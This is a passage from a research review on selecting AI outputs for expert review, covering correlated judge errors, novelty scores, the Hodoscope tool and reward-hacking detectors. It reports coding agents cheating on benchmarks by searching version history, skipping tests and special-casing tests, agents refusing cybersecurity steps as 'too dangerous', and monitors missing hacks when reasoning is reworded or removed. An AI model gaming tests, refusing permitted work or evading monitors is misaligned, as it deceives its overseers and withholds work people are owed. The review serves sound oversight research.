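The number of effective votes in a panel of ten judges falls from ten when their errors are independent to one when their errors are identical. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open models with newer commercial ones.

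| Study and panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, commercial and open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

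Judges from different companies still shared errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different model families, and keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of independent votes to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made their errors more alike. People share mistakes too, but less often, and Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six independent ones.

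Effective votes measure how much information a panel provides, not how accurate its majority vote is. The mixed panel had far more effective votes than the three commercial judges, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the commercial judges. Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the majority vote of all nine judges on every dataset.

A rough calculation from Hossain and colleagues' figures shows the trade-off between strong and varied judges when choosing what experts read. If two judges each err on 8% of pairs and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. They disagree on 6.5% of pairs. An expert who reads every disagreement finds 40% of the first judge's errors, and the first judge is wrong in half of the pairs the expert reads.

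If the second judge is instead a small open model that errs 34% of the time and has a correlation of only 0.07 with the first, the expert finds 55% of the first judge's errors but has to read 35% of all pairs. Only about one disagreement in eight involves such an error. The weak judge helps the expert find more errors in total but requires much more reading, so the strong judge is the better choice when expert time is short.

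### What a split vote indicates

No published study appears to have sent a panel's split votes to experts and counted the errors the experts found. Kohli's data come closest, because 100 people had already labelled each item. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and their verdict differed from the human majority on 9.1% of those. On the 681 items where the judges split, the panel's verdict differed from the human majority 36.9% of the time.

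About 250 of the panel's 280 errors were on items where the judges split. To find them, a reviewer would have to read two-thirds of all items and would find an error in 37% of those, a modest gain over the 28% for randomly chosen items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so an ordinary pool would probably have fewer split votes and might give a larger gain. On about 22 items, all nine judges were wrong but split between two wrong answers, so a reviewer who only chose between the judges' answers would also have been wrong.

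A split vote can mean that the item is hard but an expert can resolve it, or that it is ambiguous and people would split too. Disagreement in Kohli's panel had a rank correlation of 0.30 with disagreement among the human labellers, so ambiguity explains part of it. If several experts labelled a sample of the split items and explained their choices, the results would show which case is more common and whether a vague rubric causes some of the splits.

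Lail (2026, *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*) tries to separate the two cases using labels the organisation already has. One judge predicts how a group of people would vote, and the method counts that prediction as a certain number of human labels. Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two items, and each prediction is worth five labels. If the first item has no human labels and the second has ten, split five to five, the total entropy is 1 bit for both. But the mutual information is 0.13 bits for the first item and 0.05 for the second, so the method sends the first to an expert.

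On 3,113 items of the kind Kohli used, Lail sent the top 10% for more labels. Ranking by mutual information removed 15.0 units of error in the predicted votes, compared with 8.2 for total entropy. Choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so mutual information showed no clear advantage over this simpler method. Lail, who works at the AI evaluation company Composo AI, attributes this to the judge being about equally unfamiliar with every item. The judge's stated confidence averaged above 90% and did not track its errors.

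Ambiguity can also make judges appear to share more mistakes than they do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a decision model, a cheaper kind of judge. Three language-model judges repeated those errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. Outside medicine, only 5 of 72 errors were on items where the human raters were unanimous, so many of the 72 may be defensible readings of disputed cases. But all 12 medical errors contradicted unanimous physicians. These cases most need an expert, and selecting outputs for review by judge disagreement would have missed many of them.

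The judges may also be grading different qualities. One may favour a detailed answer because it is helpful, while another rejects it as unsafe. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) found that training without the pairs on which such objectives favour different answers lowered the average reward in all nine settings tested. These pairs can therefore be useful for training, although the study's labels came directly from the reward functions and so contained no judging mistakes. An expert reviewing such a pair should label each quality separately, since a single overall verdict would hide the trade-off.

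All nine of Kohli's judges favoured the first answer shown on RewardBench, despite instructions to ignore the order. Showing each pair again in reverse order can reveal this bias before an expert spends any time on the pair. If a judge's vote follows the position instead of the answer, that vote should not count when measuring disagreement.

Biased judges can also outvote better ones. Hossain and colleagues found that removing one group of judges with similar errors corrected the majority vote on 104 of the 319 RewardBench pairs that their open-model panel had got wrong. Finding such a group requires trusted labels, and they estimate that about 100 are enough. An organisation could get those labels from a random sample of outputs, including some on which the judges agree.

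## Novelty and unusual behaviour

A *novelty score* measures how far an output is from other outputs, regardless of how models rate its quality. It could therefore flag an unusual output for expert review even when every judge on a panel wrongly accepts it. Whether bad outputs look unusual depends on the distance measure and the outputs used for comparison.

### Measures of novelty

Most novelty scores start from an embedding, where similar texts should lie close together. The simplest score is the distance from an output to the nearest known output. Developers often use the distance to the tenth-nearest instead, so that one stray known output does not make everything near it look familiar.

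*Mahalanobis distance* measures how far an output is from the average of the known outputs, and allows for how much they normally vary:

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the output's embedding, μ is the average embedding, and Σ records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An output 10 units from the average in the first feature has a distance D of 1, while an output 5 units away in the second has a distance of 5. If the known outputs follow a bell curve, a chi-squared test converts D² into the chance that an ordinary output would lie at least that far out. That chance is 61% for the first output and about four in a million for the second.

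A single average describes the known outputs poorly if they form separate clusters, because it may fall in an empty region between them. A *kernel density estimate* avoids this problem by placing a small bell curve on every known output and adding up the curves. An output is novel if the total at its position is low.

*Farthest-point selection* instead measures each output's distance to the nearest output already picked for review, and picks the one with the largest distance. Suppose five outputs lie at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, and the first pick is 0. The second pick is 10, and the third is 2, which is two units from its nearest pick, while 1 and 9 are each one unit from theirs. This spreads the reviews across the pool and avoids near-copies, but it also favours the edges of the pool, where outputs can be strange for many reasons.

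Distance also helps remove repetitive outputs before people review them. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model that handles images and text, describes filtering candidate answers by wording, meaning and length so that annotators would compare answers that really differed.

### Unusual compared with what

People use "novel" for three different properties of an output:

- **Rare in general.** Few outputs in the pool resemble it.
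- **Unfamiliar to the reward model.** It is unlike the answers in the reward model's training data. Researchers call such an answer *out-of-distribution*.
- **Typical of one group.** It resembles outputs that are more common in one group than in another, such as a new policy's outputs compared with its predecessor's.

In the invented pool, ranking by novelty distance puts the answer in a rare format (E, at 0.9) first and the drug question (C, at 0.4) second. E may be a perfectly good answer. The faulty code (D) has a distance of only 0.2 and ties with the joke for fourth place, so an expert would reach it at position 4.5 on average, later than in a random order.

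Comparing groups could give a very different result for D. Suppose code that special-cases its tests makes up 4% of a new policy's outputs and 0.2% of its predecessor's. That twentyfold increase is a good reason to read a few examples, even though such code isn't especially rare in the new policy's outputs and the reward model's training data may include plenty of similar code.

### How Hodoscope compares groups

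Zhong and colleagues built Hodoscope to make this kind of comparison for agents. The groups can be different models on one benchmark, or one model under different conditions. The tool works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each action, such as a single command, in about ten words for what the agent did and ten for why. It leaves out the names of files and projects.
2. A second model turns the summaries into embeddings, and an algorithm called t-SNE arranges them on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
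3. The system estimates how densely each group's actions cover every part of the map.
4. For each group, it subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. It picks actions for a person to read, favouring those in regions where the group is unusually dense and those far from earlier picks.

With K groups, the density gap for group g at point x is

Δ_g(x) = f_g(x) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_h(x)

where f is a group's estimated density and the sum runs over the other groups h. If the group under review has a density of 0.30 at some point and two other groups have densities of 0.02 and 0.04, the gap is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The system then gives each action the score

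score = w(Δ) × distance to the nearest action already picked

The weight w ranges from 0.1 to 1 for positive gaps and from 0 to 0.1 for negative ones. The first pick is the action with the highest weight. Suppose one remaining action has a weight of 0.9 but is 0.1 units from an earlier pick, and another has a weight of 0.1 and is 2 units away. Their scores are 0.09 and 0.2, so the reviewer reads the second action next, even though the first is more typical of the group.

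The formula subtracts densities instead of dividing them, so it favours behaviour that is already common. If two behaviours cover equal areas of the map, one that rises from 30% to 40% of actions creates a larger gap than one that rises from zero to 5%. Tight clustering can partly offset this, because a few nearly identical actions still produce a high density.

### What the tests found

Zhong and colleagues tried the tool on three collections of coding-agent actions. They compared MiniMax-M2.5 with 14 other models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from real projects. In ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass the tests only by cheating, they compared GPT-5's behaviour on the impossible tasks with its behaviour on the solvable originals. The third collection came from SWE-bench and included the runs in which the model iQuest-Coder-V1 found official solutions in the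 version history.

The Commit0 flaw was a new discovery. The benchmark's designers had left each project's version history in place, and MiniMax-M2.5's map showed a distinctive cluster of actions that searched it. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the scores are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests the benchmark had 16 tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 therefore probably went from solving eight tasks to three, and the others each solved two fewer. A loss of two tasks could be chance, but MiniMax-M2.5 also took nearly four times as long after the fix, as expected if it now had to write the code itself.

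To measure reading effort, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict text patterns for clear misbehaviour, such as editing a test file. They then counted how many of the suspect group's actions a person would read before reaching the first match. The table gives averages over ten runs, each using a random half of the actions.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
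| Hodoscope with cheaper models from 2024 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Without a comparison group | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Farthest-point selection alone | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Poor fit to the other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random selection | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Misbehaviour made up 17% of MiniMax-M2.5's actions on Commit0, so random selection found it quickly. It made up only 1.1% of actions on the impossible tasks, where Hodoscope reached the first case about 23 times sooner than random selection.

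Farthest-point selection alone did worse than random selection on all three collections. The cheating actions formed dense clusters, and selecting only for variety does not take extra samples from a dense cluster.

The clustering variant used HDBSCAN to group the other models' actions (or, for ImpossibleBench, GPT-5's actions on the original tasks). It ranked the suspect group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. On SWE-bench it took three times as many actions as random selection, even though the researchers had used the correct answers to choose its settings. This method can't distinguish a habit that the suspect group repeats from a one-off oddity, because both fit the other groups' clusters poorly. Hodoscope instead looks for actions that are common in one group and uncommon in the rest.

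The evidence for comparing groups comes mainly from ImpossibleBench. A version that made no comparison, and instead favoured dense regions within the suspect group, did almost as well on Commit0 and SWE-bench, but on ImpossibleBench it took 62 actions on average, with a standard deviation of 72. ImpossibleBench also suits group comparison unusually well, because GPT-5 had to cheat to pass the tests in one group but not in the other.

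The measurement assumes that the reviewer already knows which group to read. A reviewer with no particular suspect among the 15 models on Commit0 might have to read the top action for each, which is still little work. The computation is also cheap, at about $35 for 11,855 SWE-bench actions, roughly the price of two lawyers' judgements in the study by Yang and colleagues.

Hodoscope is less effective at collecting many examples of the same failure, because it moves to other parts of the map after each pick. The first 20 actions it picked included, on average, 5.6 confirmed cases on Commit0 (3.3 with random selection), 1.2 on ImpossibleBench (0.2) and 1.3 on SWE-bench (0.7). The trade-off is reasonable for discovery, because once a reviewer has seen one suspicious search of the version history, a text search can find the others.

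### From discovery to automatic checks

Zhong and colleagues argue that people need such maps because judges can miss failures that nobody has described to them. In their example, the judge rated a version-history look-up as routine. The example involved one action and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, so it shows that judges can miss such failures but not how often they do.

They also tested whether examples found with the map could improve judges. The judges already had instructions to look for cheating, and the researchers added six examples picked from the map in under ten minutes. GPT-4o-mini's chance of giving a random cheating run a higher suspicion score than a random honest one rose from 0.62 to 0.68, and GPT-4.1's rose from 0.68 to 0.71.

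GPT-5.4-mini, a much stronger judge, did worse with the examples, falling from 0.97 to 0.93. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 58% of cheating runs with the examples and 86% without them. The researchers suggest that the examples may have drawn its attention away from other kinds of cheating. A separate check for each discovered pattern avoids this risk. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a monitoring system that lets a team turn a known failure into a database query or text pattern that runs on every new transcript.

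### Out-of-distribution scores for reward models

A policy can learn to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the reward model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar answers, scoring answers by how unfamiliar they are could help experts find those mistakes.

The clearest evidence that reward models are less accurate on answers unlike their training data comes from Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained a model to predict the next token in the reward model's training data, and counted an answer as unsupported if it contained any token to which this model assigned zero probability. They then paired answers generated during policy training with the original policy's answers to the same prompts, and treated a stronger reward model's preferences as correct. The reward model agreed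 with the stronger one on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers, compared with 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones.

This large difference in accuracy gives only a moderate gain when choosing what experts read. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, 33% of random pairs would contain a reward error, compared with 42% of unsupported pairs. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference, because unsupported answers became more common as training went on, and training favours answers that the reward model overrates, whether or not they are familiar.

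*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger link between novelty and reward hacking, but only with a specially trained reward model. This model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of features and learns to discard information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. The researchers then measured each answer's Mahalanobis distance from the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning, and flagged the answer if a chi-squared test gave a probability below 0.01.

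GPT-4 identified which answers showed reward hacking, such as excessive caution, repetition or missing the question. These answers lay far from the original ones, while normal answers stayed close. The pattern appeared with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets. But the outliers were more scattered in an ordinary reward model's embedding and did not reliably indicate hacking there. GPT-4 checked only for types of hacking already described by researchers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new type would stand out.

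The best distance measure also varies between settings. In InfoRM's features, Mahalanobis distance separated the hacked answers clearly, while ordinary distance and the angle between embeddings did not. *DistAL* (2026), a study of robots, found that nearest-neighbour distance predicted failure better than Mahalanobis distance. With embeddings from a later stage of the same robot model, the score for predicting failure averaged 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of tasks it was 0.31, meaning that failures were more likely in the more familiar situations.

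A familiar answer can also receive an unreliable reward. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three policies with different limits on how far they could drift from the original model. The policy with the tightest limit gave answers closest to the centre of the reward model's training data, yet the reward ensemble disagreed most about those answers, and the policy scored highest on the measure of reward hacking. This is weak evidence, since three results fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. But it is a reason not to treat distance from the training data and ensemble disagreement as interchangeable, as some researchers do. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), for example, uses the standard deviation across an ensemble's rewards to detect out-of-distribution answers.

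A reward model can also learn to recognise unfamiliar material directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) adds a second output to the reward model that indicates whether an answer belongs to a category the model handles well. Trained on artificial examples, this output was about as accurate as one trained on real ones. The paper suggests discarding rewards for unfamiliar categories. Sending a sample of those answers to experts instead would show how inaccurate the rewards are.

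### Labels chosen for novelty

There is less evidence that novelty helps in choosing useful training labels than that it helps in predicting reward errors. The closest test is the comparison by Shen and colleagues, where two rules that selected only for variety did worse than D-optimal design. Similarly, in BAL-PM, diversity helped most when combined with an uncertainty score.

*AMPO* (2025) uses variety to choose which of a policy's many answers to a prompt the policy should train on. Its selection rules produced more varied answers and better results than the usual baselines, though one of the rules needed careful tuning.

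None of these experiments had experts label the answers least familiar to a reward model and then retrained the reward model on those labels. An organisation could run this test cheaply by splitting a few hundred expert labels between unfamiliar and randomly chosen answers. If the reward model is wrong about equally often on both, the novelty score isn't worth using to select answers for expert review.

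### Objections and replies

**Most unusual behaviour is harmless.** Dar examined 10,515 runs in which four agents checked warnings from a security scanner and decided which were false alarms. Dar estimated how likely each agent was to follow one type of step with another, then looked at the least likely runs. Most of these runs were unusual because the task was. The agent had opened an uncommon type of file, such as a test or a template, and correctly dismissed the warning because the code was not part of the finished product.

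Innocent patterns take little time to dismiss. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, each discovery took less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions, although the reviewers had built the tool themselves. Grouping similar cases also helps, because a reviewer can dismiss a whole group after reading a few examples. *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for biology agents, sorted descriptions of failed attempts into 15 clusters and set aside three that showed no failure by the agents. But the clusters covered only 54% of the failed attempts, so a reviewer who read only the clusters would have missed the rest.

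**Failures that every group shares do not stand out.** If all 15 models on Commit0 had searched the version history equally often, the density gap would have been close to zero. Shared failures are common. All four of Dar's agents gave the wrong verdict on 574 of 2,737 warnings, compared with about 120 if their errors had been independent. Nearly half of the 574 were in a single project whose official labels may be wrong, but without that project all four agents were still wrong on 309 warnings, compared with an expected 65.

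A different comparison can sometimes reveal a shared failure. If every model exploits a flaw in one benchmark, comparing the same model across several benchmarks should make the behaviour stand out. Miao and colleagues compared a policy with its own earlier version. Some misbehaviour is already concentrated in one group. *AgentSpy* (2026) reports that agents read a benchmark's test files in six tasks, all involving the same model, deepseek-v4-flash.

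Changing the groups doesn't help if the agents act normally but reach the wrong conclusion. Dar compared the steps that agents took, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Two agents working on the same warning scored 0.58, while one agent working on two different warnings scored 0.29. Agents that reached opposite verdicts were almost as similar as those that agreed. In one case, two agents read the same three files in the same order but only one concluded that there was a vulnerability, so a score based on their actions wouldn't show which was right.

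**What counts as different depends on the embedding.** When Dar clustered the agents' steps by their embeddings, the steps were grouped by the subject of the code, such as database queries or web forms. Sorting the same steps by text patterns grouped them by what the agent was doing. Both groupings were informative, but a reviewer looking for unusual behaviour in the embedding clusters would mostly find code about unusual subjects.

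Hodoscope's summaries address this by removing the subject before embedding, and the SWE-bench result suggests removing it can matter a great deal. However, a summary of about twenty words can also leave out the evidence. For example, an agent that changes one expected number in a test might get the same summary as one that corrects a typo there. Running the comparison with two different kinds of summary would reduce this risk but require roughly twice as much processing.

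**There may be no suitable comparison group.** For example, a company's first agent for a new task has no predecessor. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that doesn't need a comparison group. It automates grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers label what happens in each transcript, group the labels into categories, and continue until new material adds no new categories. On six collections of agent transcripts, the resulting categories covered 73 to 91% of the failure types that people had listed, and included some that people had missed.

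This method uses language models for labelling, so it could share the judges' blind spots. The risk is probably smaller, because the model only has to describe an action, not recognise that it is wrong. "Searches the version history" would be a useful category even if the labelling model saw nothing suspicious in the search.

A misbehaviour that happens only once is hard for any of these methods to find. It won't form a dense cluster on Hodoscope's map, and it may not get its own category. A simple distance score can flag it, but will also flag outputs that are unusual for harmless reasons.

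## Reviewing the outputs with the highest reward

Training makes a policy more likely to write outputs that get high reward, including those that score higher than they should. Sending experts the highest-scoring outputs is a simple way to look for these cases, and it needs no ensemble, second judge or comparison group. It is the only selection rule covered so far that ranks the faulty code (D) first in the invented pool.

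Scores for different prompts may not be comparable, so developers can first subtract the original policy's average reward on the same prompt from each output's score. The ranking then shows which outputs gained the most reward from training.

### Why the top scores contain large errors

Suppose each output's measured reward is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The measured reward then has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51, so the best-scoring of 100 outputs has an average measured reward of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes an average of half, or 1.77. A random output has an average error of 0, so this average error of 1.77 comes entirely from picking the highest score.

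If quality has a standard deviation of σ_q and the error has one of σ_e, then

expected error = measured reward × σ_e² / (σ_q² + σ_e²)

If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of quality, error makes up four-fifths of the top score. The bias also grows with the size of the pool. When errors and quality vary equally, the best-scoring of 10,000 outputs has an average measured reward of 5.45, of which 2.72 is error.

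But an overrated output can still be good. The best-scoring of the 100 outputs has a true quality of 1.77 on average, which is better than about 96% of the pool, so an expert would probably approve it. The highest-scoring outputs are likely to be bad only if some errors are much larger than a bell curve would produce, as when a policy finds an exploit. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs use an exploit that adds 5 to their reward, and their quality is otherwise average. About ten outputs will score above 4, and seven or eight of those will use the exploit. A random sample of ten would include an exploit only about 10% of the time.

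Training has a similar effect on the whole pool. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal trained policy is

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this formula to show that mistakes among the highest-scoring outputs do the most damage. In their model, quality and reward are both spread evenly from 0 to 1. If β is 0.02, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes an output about 150 times more probable relative to its rival than it was before training.

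By their formula, a perfectly accurate reward would then produce outputs that beat 98% of the original policy's outputs on average. If the reward ranked the worst 90% of outputs in reverse order, the figure would still be 97%. If it instead ranked the best half in reverse order, the figure would fall to 52%. The formula assumes that equally good outputs always earn the same reward, which isn't guaranteed with real reward models, but these results are a good reason to check the highest-ranked outputs first.

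### Overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* is training that raises the measured reward while lowering true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They measured how far training had moved a policy from the original by the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made an output, averaged over the policy's outputs. As the divergence grew, the gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then levelled off and fell. Penalising divergence did not measurably improve the gold reward at a given divergence.

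More labels delay the fall, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper limit on the improvement in true quality:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the allowed divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. Even if p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results.

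The proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without information about the answers' quality, as they would with random selection. It therefore leaves open whether labels on high-reward outputs could do better.

### Finding hacks during training and testing

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, advise people to read some transcripts themselves before they build automatic checks. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation organisation METR and several other bodies. Their suggestions for choosing transcripts include:

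- extreme scores, whether very high or very low
- successes in suspiciously few steps, where an agent may have found an unintended shortcut
- hard tasks solved by a model that fails easier ones, if there is an outside estimate of difficulty
- tasks where the score varies widely between attempts, and attempts that barely pass or fail

They add that reading only the start and end of some transcripts lets a reviewer cover more of them.

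A reviewer who reads only the highest-scoring outputs can miss problems that appear in the low-scoring ones. In one worked example, models did unexpectedly badly on a cybersecurity test with 40 tasks. People who read the low-scoring transcripts found that some agents had declined key steps, often calling them "too dangerous".

During training, developers can also read outputs at each *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the policy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a language-model monitor that reads three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced training steps. At five minutes each, an expert would need four hours to read those 48 outputs. The expert would probably see an exploit sooner by reading the three highest-scoring outputs at each step. A sudden jump in reward is a reason to read more outputs from that part of the run,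 because the policy may have learned an exploit that works on many tasks.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a case where exploits spread in this way. While training a reasoning model on programming tasks, the company found two hacks that affected nearly all the training environments. Staff noticed each hack and patched the bugs that allowed it, and the hacking rate then fell sharply. In one published example, the model planned to add a function that would make the test program skip every test.

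Finding an exploit once is much more valuable if it is then patched, because the patch removes the reward for every later use. However, OpenAI doesn't say that high reward led staff to either hack. It used another language model, GPT-4o, to flag suspicious reasoning and actions. The case is therefore better evidence for reviewing outputs during training than for ranking them by reward.

MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts from METR, provides more direct evidence for using scores. METR staff searched existing runs for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used language models to classify transcripts. People then reviewed every suspected case. The search produced 103 runs in which a model had hacked its task without being prompted to. One agent had to make a training script run faster while producing a similar model. It skipped the training and linked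 to the reference model instead, which guaranteed a close match.

METR doesn't report how many of the 103 came from anomalous scores alone, and warns that its counts do not show how common hacking is. The search probably also missed some cases. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumes harmless but has not fully reviewed, and METR estimates that 6% of them, about 490 runs, are mislabeled.

### New labels for the trained policy

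Patching works when the flaw is in a test or an environment. If the flaw is in a reward model, developers can instead collect labels on the trained policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and a new 410-million-parameter policy.

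In the first round, the gold score fell steeply once the KL divergence passed about 200, and became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive score even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far gave the best results. Restarting the policy from the original model each time also helped, because policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover.

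A reward model with 4,000 labels should beat one with 1,000 even if all the labelled outputs came from the original policy. In a fairer test, the fourth reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons, and it still did much better than the first, which had also trained on 1,000. This supports labelling recent outputs, although the test had only four runs instead of the usual eight, and the earlier labels had shaped the policy that wrote the new answers. Wolf and colleagues labelled ordinary samples from each policy, so they did not test whether choosing its highest-scoring outputs would help more.

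A separate question is what to compare a high-scoring output with. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person wrote by hand and that training exploits. Their method, PBRR, repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs by this policy and by a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few expert demonstrations.
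3. Label pairs that each contain one run from either policy.
4. Learn a correction to the reward. If the old reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method prefers to lower the score of the worse run instead of raising the score of the better one.

They tested it on four simulated tasks that are prone to reward hacking. Each round used 361 comparisons each for traffic control and watering tomatoes, 1,521 for giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and 6,241 for setting pandemic restrictions. A program that knew the true reward labeled the comparisons. Human experts might have less work than these totals suggest. The 361 comparisons pair each of 19 runs from one policy with each of 19 from the other, so an expert could derive them by scoring the 38 runs.

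After two rounds, PBRR did substantially better than every other method on three of the tasks and matched the best alternative on traffic control. The other methods included learning a reward from scratch and comparing the trained policy's own runs, with pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement. The original experiments ran each method three times, and six more runs of each broadly confirmed the results.

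The tomato task shows why comparing a policy's runs only with each other can fail. The agent moves around a grid and earns true reward for each tomato it waters. If it steps on a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered and the hand-written reward is high, so the trained policy goes straight to the sprinkler and stays there. When the labeller compares two such runs, the better one is whichever passed more tomatoes on the way. The correction raises the reward for those squares, and the next policy takes the same route to the sprinkler. A run by the reference policy waters a few tomatoes and avoids the sprinkler, so when the labeller prefers it to a run by the trained policy, the correction lowers the reward for the sprinkler.

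The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised one. When half the comparisons were between two runs of the trained policy, learning was less efficient and less stable overall, although the final result on the pandemic task was better. These are control tasks with small networks, so the finding may not carry over fully to language models. But it suggests that an expert labelling the faulty code (D) should compare it with an honest attempt at the same problem, because comparing it with another program that special-cases its tests would give the reward model very little information about special-casing.

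Comparing two high-scoring answers can still help if both are honest. Zhang and colleagues used *rubrics*, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. They scored a pool of answers from strong models with the current rubric, took the top two, and had GPT-4.1 write criteria that distinguished them. They then trained a policy on the revised rubric and compared its answers with those of a stronger model.

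On health questions, the policy won 21.7% of these comparisons with a rubric written from the prompt alone. One round of revision with two very good answers raised this to 26.5%, while a round with two weaker answers raised it to 22.4%. Four rounds with very good answers from a varied group of models raised it to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons and may favour its own criteria. However, scores on HealthBench, a separate test based on experts' rubrics, also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. The experiment had no version with randomly chosen answers, so it supports revising rubrics with better answers more than it supports ranking by reward.

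### Cheap detectors for long transcripts

Reading the top-scoring outputs is slow if each one is a long record of an agent's work. OpenAI calls it "impractical—if not impossible" for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a superior programmer. A detector that ranks transcripts by how suspicious they look can further narrow the set to read.

*Terminal Wrench* (2026) provides 3,632 transcripts of agents exploiting flaws in 331 environments, for testing such detectors. The researchers asked GPT-5.4 to score each transcript, then repeated the test with the agent's written reasoning reworded to remove mentions of hacking, and again with the reasoning removed. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) used the same collection to train a detector with 14 million parameters on a laptop. They estimate that it costs about a ten-thousandth as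 much per transcript as the GPT-5.4 judge.

In the table, the ranking score is the chance that the detector scores a random hacked run as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the share of hacked runs caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest runs.

| Detector and what it reads | Ranking score | Hacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full transcript | 0.97 | 82% |
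| GPT-5.4, reworded reasoning | 0.95 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 0.92 | 44% |
| Small detector, reworded reasoning | 0.95 | 83% |
| Small detector, reasoning removed afterwards | 0.62 | 9% |
| Small detector, trained without reasoning | 0.76 | 23% |

The two detectors had somewhat different test sets, so the drop for each detector is more informative than the differences between them. Both relied heavily on what the agent wrote about its plans. The figures in the first row are probably too high, because the agents had instructions to hack and sometimes mentioned those instructions in their reasoning.

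Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain hacks. At a false alarm rate of 5%, any detector would flag 495 honest transcripts. The small detector with access to reasoning would also flag 83 hacks, so 14% of its flagged transcripts would contain a hack. A detector trained without reasoning would flag 23 hacks, or 4% of its flagged transcripts. That is still better than the 1% in a random sample, but experts would have to read many honest transcripts.

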